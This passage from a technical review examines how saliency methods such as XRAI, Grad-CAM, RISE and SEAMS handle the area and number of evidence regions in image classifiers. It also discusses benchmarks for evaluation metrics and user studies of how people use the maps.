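Maps from pixel gradients and Integrated Gradients tend to consist of many specks, but Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) show in *XRAI* that the specks need not reflect separate pieces of evidence. They built functions of two pixels that reach 1 when both pixels have the value 127 and fall sharply if either changes. Both pixels matter equally at that point, but the gradient there is zero, so it assigns no importance to either. Integrated Gradients sometimes assigns zero to one of them because its path from the baseline includes points far from the image.

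The sum over both pixels is more reliable than either value alone, since the values must add up to the change in output. The same holds for larger areas. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, both animals had some pixels with positive values and some with negative values for the class "cat", but the sum was positive over the cat's box and negative over the dog's.

XRAI uses these sums. It divides the image into overlapping segments at six scales, computes Integrated Gradients with a black and a white baseline, and repeatedly adds the segment with the highest total attribution per unit of area. In a photograph of two goldfinches, the first 3% of the image it selects is one bird, and the first 10% includes both.

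Kapishnikov and colleagues found that Grad-CAM tends to pick one area and expand it as the threshold falls. On a photograph of a spaniel, it started at one eye, while XRAI marked both eyes and the snout separately. When an image had several objects, the area Grad-CAM highlighted was often between them. These examples come from selected images, so they don't show how often this happens.

XRAI and Grad-CAM did about equally well when the test measured only whether the selected parts kept the prediction. Kapishnikov and colleagues used a version of the insertion test that tracked the share of the original class probability that returned. On ResNet-50, XRAI scored 0.749, Grad-CAM 0.760, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline 0.515. On Inception, another convolutional network, they scored 0.720, 0.703 and 0.530. XRAI led Grad-CAM more clearly on images with outlined objects, with an F1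 score (which combines precision and coverage) of 0.786 against 0.715. This difference could arise because some objects are redundant for the prediction. If one bird is enough for the label, adding the second improves the overlap with the outlines but not the prediction.

They plotted recovery against the compressed file size of the partly restored image because they thought plotting it against area would penalise connected regions. A few pixels along an object's edges can convey more than the same number inside a smooth patch.

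XRAI can highlight too much because it adds whole segments, which follow edges in the image. If the model uses only part of a segment, XRAI still marks the rest. A map that fits an object neatly may therefore reflect the segmentation more than the model.

### Random masks and the size of the holes

RISE averages over random masks, which gives neutral pixels some of the credit for important ones. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, calls this saliency misattribution. When he increased the share of the image left visible in a demonstration on a picture of a dog and a cat, the score of a neutral cell moved closer to that of the dog's cell. The cat's cell stayed low because showing the cat lowers the probability of "dog".

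The 100-cell grid shows how the effect depends on area. Suppose each cell is visible with probability one half and the output equals the share of the evidence still visible. A neutral cell's expected score is 0.5. An evidence cell's is 0.55 when there are ten evidence cells, but only 0.508 when there are sixty. With 8,000 masks, the number that RISE used for ResNet-50, the sampling error in the difference between two cells is about 0.008. This is a sixth of the gap between evidence and neutral cells when the evidence is small, and about the same size as the gap when it is large. A neutral cell would then outrank a cell of the large evidence about 15% of the time. Rescaling the map removes the uniform background of 0.5 but leaves this noise, so the large evidence looks broken up even though the model uses all of it evenly.

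Sakowicz writes that misattribution diminishes as the number of masks grows. In this model, only the noise does, and the background stays at 0.5.

The size of the hidden squares sets the size of the region that RISE can find. Sakowicz observed that grids with fewer than about six cells per side gave stable but coarse maps, while grids with more than 12 gave noisy ones unless he used over 10,000 masks. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021) point out in *Believe The HiPe* that the right size depends on the evidence, which nobody knows in advance. Their method, HiPe, hides large patches first and then subdivides only those whose scores reach the midpoint of the map's scores so far.

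Cooper and colleagues tested HiPe on artificial 256×256-pixel images with one blurred spot, 4 or 32 pixels across, using a "model" that added up the pixel values. They report better maps than RISE at both sizes, from far fewer masks. Because each image had only one spot, the test doesn't show how HiPe handles a second. HiPe doesn't refine a region whose score stays below the midpoint, and because it hides one patch at a time, it can miss redundant regions, as occlusion does.

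The boundaries of the hidden cells can also change the apparent number of regions. Sakowicz drew a mesh over a photograph of several goldfish, with each fish in its own cell. When he split the cell with the most salient fish, a different fish became the most salient. After he split that one too, no fish stood out when all the maps shared the same colour scale. RISE shifts its grid at random for each mask, which reduces this problem.

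Competition between classes can leave holes in a salient region. With most of the image visible, Sakowicz's map for "bull mastiff" was darkest over the eyes and snout, which the breed shares with pugs and shih-tzus. These features raise the probability of those other breeds and so lower that of "bull mastiff". He concluded that the classifier needs the features, because maps made with less of the image visible included them and scored better.

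A different failure occurs when the evidence is large and the hidden patch is too small to remove enough of it. Klotz and colleagues covered part of a farmland scene with a black rectangle, and the probability of "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. LIME has the same problem because the prediction barely changes unless most superpixels are hidden. It then gives them all nearly equal weights, and the map looks broad because the test was too weak to distinguish between them.

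### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16×16 pixels, and turns each into a vector before any patch can influence another. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found visible patches in gradient maps from the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but not from two ResNets. The gradient returns to the pixels through each patch separately, which limits the map's effective resolution to the patch size. The paper's maps show how parts of training images influenced a prediction, but in a vision transformer the gradients for ordinary saliency maps reach the pixels the same way.

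Attention maps in some transformers also show isolated spots because a few patches with little information of their own get unusually high attention from the summary token, the extra vector that many of these networks use for classification. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) notes that the remaining patches then have values too low to see clearly. The spots do reflect something in the network, which may store information about the whole image in those patches, but they don't show which parts of the image that information came from.

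*DAVE* (2026) compares its own gradient-based method with several others on transformers and describes patch patterns, diffuse responses and fragments that reach into the background. The comparison is visual and treats responses outside the object as faults. But the network could have used the background as evidence, and a visual comparison can't rule that out.

Highlighted areas reported in different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method. According to *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), some versions score patches, others show attention from the summary token, and papers often omit how they combined the gradients. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares the size of the areas several methods highlight with the model's evidence on the same images.

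### Minimal sufficient masks as a yardstick

One possible yardstick is the smallest part of an image that preserves the output. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) search for it in *What Pixels Are Enough?* with a method called SEAMS, which adjusts a mask over the pixels to keep a chosen output close to its original value while penalizing the mask's size. SEAMS fills the hidden part with a mix of a heavily blurred copy of the image and a distorted one.

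The table gives the average mask size over ten ImageNet photographs, as a share of the image.

| Output to preserve | ViT-S/16 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of one class | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Summary vector of the whole image | 8.6% | 11.3% | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Vectors of all patches | 6.3% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 8.5% |

A single cell of a 7×7 grid is larger than any of the class-probability masks, so nearly every class activation map highlights too much if those masks are the standard. But a small sufficient mask doesn't prove that a larger map is wrong.

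The class probability a mask preserves depends on what fills the area outside it. It averaged 0.934 across the ten images with a blurred fill, but only 0.682 with plain grey. For a spaniel, it fell from 0.93 to 0.34. The blurred surroundings therefore supplied part of the evidence, though the mask doesn't mark them.

The search also stops at one sufficient set. In photographs with several strawberries or monitors, SEAMS tended to mark one or a few, while DAVE marked them all. Both can be correct, because one strawberry may be enough for the prediction even if they all affect the output. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) found three to six separate sufficient views per image in its examples, such as a cat's eye or ear.

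Whether a mask highlights too much or breaks the evidence up depends on which output it has to preserve. In one image of a sundae, the network gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The masks for these two labels covered 1.6% and 1.4% of the image, in different places. The mask for the summary vector covered 10.5% and included both areas.

The masked region also changes with the network. Masks from ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny for the same class had an IoU of 0.13, compared with about 0.6 for repeated searches on one network. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) likewise reports that minimal sufficient sets differ in size and position between architectures and are larger for misclassified images. A fixed expected area would therefore favour some networks' maps over others'.

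A network can use the pixels in another network's mask even when the two masks overlap little. Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels from one network's map and filled in the rest from their neighbours with the ROAD method. ConvNeXt-Tiny gave the right class a probability of 67.7% with its own mask and 53.6% with the transformer's. Randomly scattered pixels gave 43.9%, more than the 28.1% for the transformer's Integrated Gradients map, because the fill can reconstruct much of the picture from an even scatter. A solid box at the centre gave 17.4%. A scattered map can therefore score well on this test without locating any evidence.

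Removing the marked pixels directly tests whether evidence remains elsewhere. On ViT-B/16, keeping only the top 10% of pixels gave a class probability of 74.2% for SEAMS and 26.0% for LeGrad, a gradient method for transformers. Removing the most salient pixels first gave an average probability of 39.7% for SEAMS and 23.2% for LeGrad, where lower is better. LeGrad was much worse at finding a small set of pixels sufficient for the prediction, but better at finding the pixels necessary for it. Part of the gap in the removal test arises because SEAMS's very small mask barely ranks the pixels outside it, so the test removes them in a nearly arbitrary order.

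## Controlled tests of the metrics

SEAMS and LeGrad each did better on one of two tests, and it is unclear which test is more reliable because nobody knows exactly what the network based its predictions on. Controlled tests avoid this problem. Researchers design images whose labels follow a rule they choose, train a network on them, and confirm that the network follows the rule. They can then draw the correct map and check whether a metric ranks it above worse maps.

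Comparing metrics with one another is a weaker substitute for a controlled test. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) compared metrics on eight datasets and found that different metrics seem to measure different properties of a map. Disagreement between metrics suggests that some of them misjudge faithfulness, but it can't show which. A metric's settings can also make its scores depend on salient area. The paper's deletion test stops once 15% of the pixels are gone, to keep the images from becoming too unnatural. In the toy model, this removes all of the evidence at a = 0.1, but only a quarter of it at a = 0.6.

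### Coloured shapes on busy backgrounds

Domeniconi and colleagues tested metrics against known evidence when they introduced ARCC. They drew filled or empty circles, squares and triangles, with random colour, rotation, size and position, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six classes had the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds differed from the training ones, so the background could not help a classifier. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy on the test images.

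The outline of the shape then served as the correct map. Domeniconi and colleagues computed maps with ten saliency methods and compared each map L with the true mask M by cosine similarity:

similarity = Σᵢ LᵢMᵢ / (√Σᵢ Lᵢ² × √Σᵢ Mᵢ²)

A good metric should give high scores to maps with high similarity, so they correlated each metric with similarity. They also correlated each metric with a score from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds whose parts can be removed one at a time. This score averages three checks: whether a map covers the parts the network needs, whether its values match the effect of removing each part, and whether it changes properly when the target class changes.

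On the shapes, ARCC had the highest correlation with the correct answer. On FunnyBirds, the correlations for ARCC and ROAD were too close to tell apart. Average Drop had the lowest correlation on both datasets, despite its wide use. The paper plots the correlations but doesn't give their values, and it calls them Pearson in the text and Spearman in the caption.

High accuracy shows that the networks relied on the shapes, but not that they used every pixel. A network might recognise a triangle from one corner. A map of that corner would be faithful but have low similarity to the full mask.

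### Cosine similarity also depends on area

For maps made only of zeros and ones, cosine similarity equals the square root of the product of precision and coverage. A map of all ones has full coverage and a precision of a, so its similarity is √a. The table applies the formula to the 100-cell grid with the evidence in two equal regions.

| Map | Similarity at a = 0.1 | Similarity at a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
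| Both regions exactly | 1 | 1 |
| One region exactly | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The whole image | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Random values between 0 and 1 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

When the evidence is large, highlighting the whole image gets a higher cosine similarity than marking one region perfectly. When the evidence is small, spreading beyond it lowers the similarity sharply. Domeniconi and colleagues deliberately included very small shapes to challenge coarse maps. These shapes probably account for part of Average Drop's poor result, because Average Drop, unlike cosine similarity, doesn't penalize a map for spreading beyond the shape.

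Cosine similarity may also favour ARCC over ROAD, because it depends on a map's values. If ten evidence cells have the value 1, half of the other 90 cells have 0.1, and the rest have 0, the similarity is 0.98. Raising every value to the power 1/8 turns 0.1 into 0.75 and lowers the similarity to 0.53. ROAD stays the same because the order of the cells doesn't change, but ARCC changes because it includes the map's mean value. Part of ARCC's lead on the shapes could therefore come from measuring the same thing as cosine similarity. That would fit the tie on FunnyBirds, which compares whole parts of the bird rather than single pixels.

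In the toy model, a perfect map's ARCC falls as the evidence gets larger, from 0.96 at a = 0.1 to 0.55 at a = 0.6, while its cosine similarity stays at 1. The study's shapes varied in size, but Domeniconi and colleagues don't report results by size, so this prediction remains untested.

### One region or several

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, controlled how many regions a network uses. Their images were 64×64 pixels, with up to three white objects at random positions on a black background: a letter (A or B), a 10×10-pixel box and a 4×4-pixel box. The combinations of objects gave 12 groups. They decided which objects mattered by choosing a label for each group, then checked on new images from every group that the network had learned the labeling rule.

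They trained networks on seven rules. Two rules depended on a single object, either the large box or the letter. Another gave the label 1 only when both boxes were present. The other four were conditional. For example, if the small box was present, the large box decided the label, and otherwise the letter did.

Kim and colleagues scored ten leading saliency methods with IoU and with mass accuracy, which they computed separately for the relevant and irrelevant objects. They counted a score above 0.5 as a success. They added mass accuracy because IoU keeps only the top pixels and can miss substantial values on irrelevant objects.

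When the network used one object, most methods passed on average, except plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), deconvolution and guided backpropagation. But relevant objects received a smaller share of the map's total when more objects were visible, although the rule had not changed.

All methods did worse on the rules that involved several objects. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely reached an average mass accuracy of 0.5, and no method reached 0.5 on IoU. In one conditional setting, most methods succeeded on images with only the small box but failed on images with only the large one. In the images with only the large box, the label also depended on the small box being absent, and a saliency map has no obvious place to mark a missing object.

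The same pattern appeared with AlexNet, VGG16 and networks trained to resist adversarial changes to the image. Replacing the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums lowered the scores further. The experiments did not include transformers.

Comparing the large-box rule with the two-box rule nearly isolates the effect of the number of regions, because the evidence covers 2.4% of the image under the first rule and 2.8% under the second. But the small box contains only 16 of the 116 relevant pixels. A map that marks the large box but misses the small one has a mass accuracy of 1. Its IoU is at least 0.76, even if the other 16 pixels it selects are all wrong, so it succeeds on both metrics. Since missing the small region has little effect on these scores, the failures must come mainly from highlighting irrelevant objects or background. Two boxes of equal size would properly test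 whether maps miss a region.

### Testing a metric without known evidence

MetaQuantus, the framework that Klotz and colleagues used on satellite images, compares a metric's scores before and after slight and strong disturbances, so it doesn't require a correct map. After a slight disturbance, the scores should keep a similar distribution and rank the saliency methods in the same order. After a strong one, the distribution should change and the scores should get worse. The reliability rating is the average of these four results, each from 0 to 1.

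Klotz and colleagues rated ten metrics on three datasets, using 512 images for each test. The table gives the averages.

| Metric | What it measures | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Largest change in the map under slight noise | 0.79 |
| Average sensitivity | Average change in the map under slight noise | 0.68 |
| Parameter randomisation | How much more complex the map gets when the network's weights are random | 0.68 |
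| Entropy | Concentration of the map | 0.63 |
| Random logit | Similarity between maps for different classes | 0.60 |
| IROF | Fall in the output as image segments disappear | 0.60 |
| Gini index | Concentration of the map | 0.57 |
| Faithfulness estimate | Correlation between a map's values and the fall in output | 0.56 |
| Rank accuracy | Overlap with the annotated class | 0.52 |
| Top-k intersection | Overlap with the annotated class | 0.51 |

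A metric that always returned the same value would pass both checks for slight disturbances and fail both for strong ones, so it would get about 0.5. The two localisation scores are barely above that. Klotz and colleagues attribute this to images filled by a single land-cover class, where every map gets a perfect score.

The area that the evidence covers also affects the removal metrics. In a farmland scene, the class probability was still 0.98 after the test removed the most salient 10% of pixels, and 0.64 after it removed half, because the remaining fields contained similar evidence. Klotz and colleagues therefore tried IROF with the least salient segments removed first. This raised its reliability from 0.64 to 0.75 on Sentinel-2 images, with the mean value as the fill. A black fill with the usual order gave 0.61, and a uniform random fill gave 0.58.

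A high rating doesn't mean that a metric identifies good maps. The two most reliable stability metrics measure how little a map changes under noise, and a map can be stable and wrong. Random maps scored better on average sensitivity than all five real methods on two of the three datasets. MetaQuantus can show that a metric is insensitive or erratic, but only a test with known evidence can show whether the metric gives the right map a better score.

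### Objects that stand out

Planted objects are often easy to see, and some saliency methods respond to prominence regardless of what the network has learned. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs, some with a translucent watermark. In one version of the training data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark, so it helped predict the class. In another, half of each class had it, so it carried no information about the class. A third version had no watermarks.

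The networks learned from the informative watermark. Those trained on the first version had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 on similar images but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. If saliency maps reflected this, they should have given the watermark much more weight for these networks than for the others.

Clark and colleagues divided the saliency map's average value inside the watermarked area by its average over the whole image. This ratio is useful because uninformative random maps score about 1 whatever the size of the area. Under all three kinds of training, the ratio was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it didn't. Across five saliency methods, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced across classes during training explained at most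 3%. An edge-detection filter, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps.

Reversing the colour code gave the clearest evidence that the maps depend on raw pixel values. Clark and colleagues stored dark pixels as high numbers and bright ones as low numbers, then retrained the networks. The networks were about as accurate as before, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the watermark less weight than the same area without it. For Integrated Gradients and similar methods, this follows partly from the formula, because pixels with high numbers tend to get larger values when the baseline is zero.

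The result is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because an uninformative watermark can still change a network's output. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs, 0.87 when half of each class had the watermark and 0.85 when most dogs and few cats had it. The watermark therefore affected at least some predictions. A direct test would compare the weight on each watermark with how much removing it changes the output. Clark and colleagues also used only one convolutional architecture and did not test class activation maps.

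Even with these limits, the finding is a warning for benchmarks. On a black image with one white box, an edge filter finds the evidence without using the network, and a saliency method that mostly marks edges could do the same. Adding equally prominent but irrelevant objects exposes this failure. When Kim and colleagues added such objects, Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly all the objects in the image, whichever rule the network followed. They also scored random maps and an edge filter as baselines.

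Prominent shapes can also distort a test of metrics. If every method finds a shape because it stands out, the maps differ mainly in how much background they add. A metric that rewards small highlighted areas will agree well with the correct answer, even if it can't detect a map that marks the wrong object. The busy backgrounds in the ARCC study reduce this risk but may not remove it, since a plain coloured shape can still stand out in a crowded drawing. Clark and colleagues recommend planting features that match the surrounding image more closely.

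### Bird parts and tetrominoes

Two other benchmarks include several regions but do not vary their number and area separately. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extend the FunnyBirds approach to silhouettes, time series and tables of data. For the silhouettes, they define the importance of a bird part S as the fall in output when it disappears:

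g = f(x) − f(x without S)

The training images include birds with missing parts, so the network is familiar with this kind of alteration. This avoids much of the fill problem in deletion tests, but redundancy is still a problem. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify the species, removing only one of them changes nothing, and the "correct" map gives both a value of zero.

This approach also gives large parts more weight. Every pixel in a part receives the part's full importance, so if a beak of 2 cells and a body of 30 cells have the same effect, the body holds 94% of the correct map's total. A saliency method that splits each part's importance among its pixels would give each part half of the total, and would score worse when its distribution is compared with the correct map's. The design of the birds determines the size and number of the parts, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues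 don't vary either separately.

XAI-TRIS uses tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from Tetris, on noisy 64×64 images. According to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025), its simplest task has one shape per image, a T at the upper left for one class and an L at the lower right for the other. Another task moves and rotates a single shape. In the XOR task, both shapes are always present, and the class depends on whether each is added to or subtracted from the noise, so the network needs both. Compared with the single-shape tasks, the XOR task doubles both the number of regions and the area of the evidence, so a drop in a method's score could come from either change.

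The benchmark's correct map may also be too small. Suppose one pixel contains signal plus noise and another contains only the same noise. The best model subtracts the second from the first, so its output depends on both, although the second pixel alone carries no information about the class. Gjølbye and colleagues call such a pixel a suppressor and design their method, PatternLocal, to leave it out of the map. This suits a map meant to show which pixels carry information about the class, but a map of what the model used should include the suppressor. In the XAI-TRIS tasks with spatially smooth noise, the model can use background pixels this way, so the evidence it uses can cover more of the image than the tetrominoes do.

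### Crossing area, number and logic

An experiment that separates these factors would need six kinds of image. The evidence would cover a small or large part of the image, perhaps 5% or 40%, and at each size it would form one region, two redundant regions or two regions that are both needed. The two regions would be equal in size and together cover as much area as the single one. Each image would also contain irrelevant objects that cover as much area as the evidence and stand out as much, so the evidence can't cover more than half of the image.

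A network may use only part of a large region if a corner is enough to predict the label. One way to prevent this is to fill the region with noisy patches, each slightly more likely to be red in one class and blue in the other. No single patch then determines the label, so the network has to combine many of them to be accurate. With two regions, showing each alone and then hiding each in turn would test whether the network needs both or can use either one.

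Every metric would then score the correct map and five deliberately poor ones: a constant map, random values, an edge filter, a map of only one region and a map that merges two regions. Within each kind of image, the correct map should score highest. A metric that averages over images should also give the correct map the same score in all six kinds. The toy model predicts some failures. If the evidence covers more than about half of the image, the half-valued map can beat a perfect one on ADCC, and if the evidence covers 40%, it should come close. With two redundant regions, a map of one should tie with a map of both on insertion.

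The table shows which of the six cases the studies above cover with known evidence in images.

| Evidence | Small area | Large area |
|---|---|---|
| One region | Kim and colleagues (one box); Domeniconi and colleagues (one shape, mixed sizes) | No separate results |
| Two jointly needed regions | Kim and colleagues (two unequal boxes) | None |
| Two redundant regions | None | None |

Other benchmarks may cover the remaining cases. The AND and OR datasets of Schwenke and Atzmueller include redundant evidence, but their inputs are short sequences with no image area. The evidence in the satellite images covers a large area, but nobody knows exactly what the networks used in them. Only Domeniconi and colleagues tested removal metrics such as ROAD against known evidence. Kim and colleagues compared saliency methods, so even the cases they cover provide little information about deletion, insertion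 or ADCC.

The images that Kim and colleagues built could also be used to test redundancy if relabelled. Nine of their 12 groups contain at least one box. Labelling those nine groups 1 and the other three 0 would make the boxes redundant whenever both are present, whereas the existing two-box rule makes both necessary. The same test images would serve both rules, so any difference in a metric's scores between the rules could not come from the area or number of the boxes. The test would require enlarging the small box to the size of the large one and adding training images from the three groups without boxes to balance the classes.

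## What a good evaluation should reward

A controlled test needs a correct map, and researchers disagree about which map is correct, partly because they want maps for different purposes.

### Four aims

Poolpol and colleagues want a saliency map to be complete, meaning that it identifies every image region that substantially influences the model's output and no other region.

A minimal explanation is the smallest part of the image that is enough for the output. Kelly and Chockler's sufficient explanations and the SEAMS masks are meant to be minimal in this sense. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that in research on text, a "rationale" usually means the shortest part of a text that still yields the same label.

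Readability is how easily a viewer can take in the map, and the usual assumption is that a few compact regions are easiest. Subhash and colleagues note that there is often a tradeoff between keeping an explanation simple and describing the model accurately.

Other researchers compare maps with human annotations. For *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) asked ten people per image to outline the areas that best represent the object, and combined the outlines into a graded mask. They state that comparing maps with this mask doesn't measure faithfulness. They assume the map reflects the model, and test whether the model's reasons match the ones people would give.

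Users also disagree about whether a map should be minimal. *Saliency Cards* (2022), a proposal for documenting saliency methods, interviewed nine people about their needs. Two considered minimality essential, three useful and four unimportant. A computational biologist wanted minimal maps because colleagues would otherwise have to check hundreds of amino acids. A developer of saliency methods wanted every relevant feature, because a minimal map might omit a spurious correlation that the model had learned. A radiologist, used to noise in medical images, didn't expect minimal maps.

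### Two strips and two verdicts

Completeness and minimality conflict when evidence is redundant. A cell influences the output if hiding it changes the output for at least one choice of which other cells are hidden. In the earlier example of two redundant strips of five cells, all ten cells influence the output, because hiding any one of them changes it once the other strip is hidden.

| Map | Redundant: influential cells marked | Redundant: cells beyond the smallest sufficient set | Jointly needed: influential cells marked | Jointly needed: cells beyond the smallest sufficient set |
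|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both strips | 10 of 10 | 5 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| One strip | 5 of 10 | 0 | 5 of 10 | Not sufficient |

When two strips are redundant, completeness favours the map that marks both, while minimality favours a map that marks only one. If the model needs both strips, the map of both is right under either aim. Evaluators therefore have to state whether a map should show everything the model can use or only enough to produce the output. Someone looking for shortcuts, such as the shorts in the tennis photograph, needs a map of everything the model can use.

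Comprehensiveness, a removal score that measures the fall in the output when the marked part is hidden, has also been interpreted in opposite ways. Subhash and colleagues take a high value as a sign that a map contains few irrelevant features, while *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes the score as measuring whether a map has found all the features that contribute. Neither interpretation is reliable when strips are redundant. A map of the whole image gets the highest possible value, 1, although 90 of its cells are irrelevant. A map of one cell from each strip also gets 1, although it omits eight of the ten influential cells.

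### When a faithful map gets a bad score

Scoring maps by their agreement with human annotation can penalize a faithful map if the model relies on a shortcut. Suppose an animal covers 20 cells of the grid, but the classifier responds only to a four-cell watermark in the corner. A map that marks exactly the watermark has a mass accuracy of 0, below the 0.20 expected from a random map. A map that marks exactly the animal scores 1, even though it is wrong about the model. *Saliency Cards* therefore recommends comparing maps with human annotation only in tests where the model is known to rely on the annotated features.

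People who use annotations can reply that they want to know whether the model uses the right areas of the image. A low score helps answer that, but it doesn't show what caused it. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023) lists three possible reasons for low similarity between human and machine maps: the network uses unsuitable areas, the saliency method misreports the areas it uses, or people are wrong about which areas matter.

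People can be wrong about which parts of a scene matter most for recognising it. Müller and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which participants ranked 50 segments of a scene by their relevance to its class. They put the main object first and neglected the surroundings. Other participants then saw the segments one after another, and they needed fewer segments to recognise the scene in the network's order than in the order the first group had chosen.

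Rewarding compactness can lower a faithful map's score even when the model has learned nothing spurious. When the evidence covers a large area, the Gini index favours a map that omits most of it over the correct map. Penalising the number of regions would likewise favour a map with one strip when the model needs two. Compactness is a fair basis for choosing between equally faithful maps, but it can't show whether maps are equally faithful.

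### What user studies have found

Few user studies vary the size of the highlighted part. The ones described here do not control the number of regions, so they give no direct evidence on how many regions people can use.

*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) varied how much of each photograph of a face was visible. Its 62 participants judged whether each face showed anger or happiness, and could answer "I don't know". Three saliency methods ranked the pixels, and each photograph appeared in ten steps, from 5% of its pixels to 60%. Each participant made 300 judgements.

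With 6% of the pixels visible, participants named an emotion in 663 of 1,860 judgements. Guided backpropagation led to the most accurate answers, followed by LRP and the plain gradient. The differences were largest with about 15% of the pixels visible and vanished above 45%, where participants recognised the emotion with every method. Comparing the three methods only at 60% would have shown no difference between them.

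The classifier's accuracy on the same masked images gave no clear ranking, and Biessmann and Refiano conclude that scores computed without people don't represent what people find useful. This is weak evidence because the classifier was too inaccurate for a removal test to measure much. It was right on 59% of the full photographs, while always answering "happiness" would have been right on 61%, since 69 of the 114 showed happiness.

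Their winning method, guided backpropagation, also gives reason for caution about usefulness as a standard. It was among the few methods that failed even the single-object tasks of Kim and colleagues, and participants who saw its maps tended to repeat the classifier's wrong answers more often.

Shen and colleagues trained a model to extract varying amounts of a film review, from 10% to 50%, and asked 110 crowdworkers to guess the review's sentiment from the extract alone. They used 100 reviews that the model had classified correctly. As a control, they extracted random words of the same total length, also in continuous runs. The table gives the readers' F1 scores for negative reviews.

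| Share of the review shown | Model's extract | Random extract |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Across all reviews, readers who saw the shortest extracts were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for those who saw random text. The benefit levelled off at about 40%. The shortest extract that is enough for a model can therefore be too short for a person, so minimality and readability are separate aims, even though both seem to favour small maps. The study covers one collection of reviews and one extraction method, and the results may differ for images.

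Müller and colleagues held the area constant. They showed 24 people the most important 5% of each of 60 photographs, with the rest black, and asked whether it matched a label such as "desert" or "office". The visible part was chosen using other people's eye movements, other people's drawings, Grad-CAM or XRAI, and could be one region or several. The error rates were 6.0% for eye movements, 7.1% for drawings, 9.5% for Grad-CAM and 13.2% for XRAI.

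Response times also depended on the kind of image. XRAI's areas slowed people down on indoor scenes and landscapes, but on lighthouses and windmills people responded to them about as fast as to Grad-CAM's (962 and 980 milliseconds). On landscapes, people responded about equally fast to areas from eye movements, drawings and Grad-CAM, although an earlier study by the same group found that human and machine areas overlapped least on these images. Different parts of a desert evidently identify it equally well, so low overlap with an annotation doesn't necessarily mean a map is less useful.

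Grad-CAM and XRAI both produce connected regions, so connectedness can't explain the difference between them, but it may still matter. Müller and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Lu and colleagues in which people classified images more accurately when shown connected regions from one method than when shown scattered pixels from others. The methods also chose different pixels, so the benefit could have come from the pixels' location.

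Ratings and performance lead to different conclusions. Mohseni and colleagues asked 200 people to rate Grad-CAM maps for photographs of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. The ratings correlated more strongly with graded human masks (0.428) than with plain outlines of the animals (0.268). They also fell more steeply with how much of the animal a map missed (slope −0.306) than with how much background it highlighted (−0.121). These raters cared more about coverage than about surplus area, the opposite of what a compactness score rewards. However, the images with much highlighted background included several small animals, so error type and object size varied together.

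No participant rated any map below 3, even maps that marked only one of several animals and agreed poorly with both masks. Mohseni and colleagues suspect that raters paid less attention to such incomplete maps. The raters may also have thought one cat was enough to justify the label "cat", which would mean they judged the maps by minimality.

It is uncertain whether saliency maps help people. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies and found that maps made no difference more often than they helped, and sometimes made performance worse. People also tended to take a map as a sign that the model was right. Among the studies described in this report, Shitole and colleagues found the largest gain, using a graph of alternative sufficient sets. The graph shows more regions than a heatmap, but also shows how they combine.

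### The lesson from eye-fixation benchmarks

Models that predict where people look can also rank very differently depending on the metric. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2017) attributes much of this disagreement to submitting the same map for every metric.

One approach separates the model from the map. The model gives each point of an image a probability that a person will look there. The map is the grid of numbers expected to score best on a given metric if those probabilities are right. One metric averages the standardised map's values at the points where people looked, and its best map is the probabilities themselves. Another correlates the map with a blurred record of where people looked, so its best map is a blurred version of the probabilities.

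Kümmerer and colleagues tested this on an invented gaze distribution, where they knew the true probabilities. They drew 1,000 sets of 100 fixations and scored five maps on seven metrics. Each map did best on the metrics it was made for. They then compared six published models on 1,003 photographs viewed by 15 people. The seven metrics ranked the models inconsistently on their original maps, but gave the same ranking when each model supplied the appropriate map for each metric.

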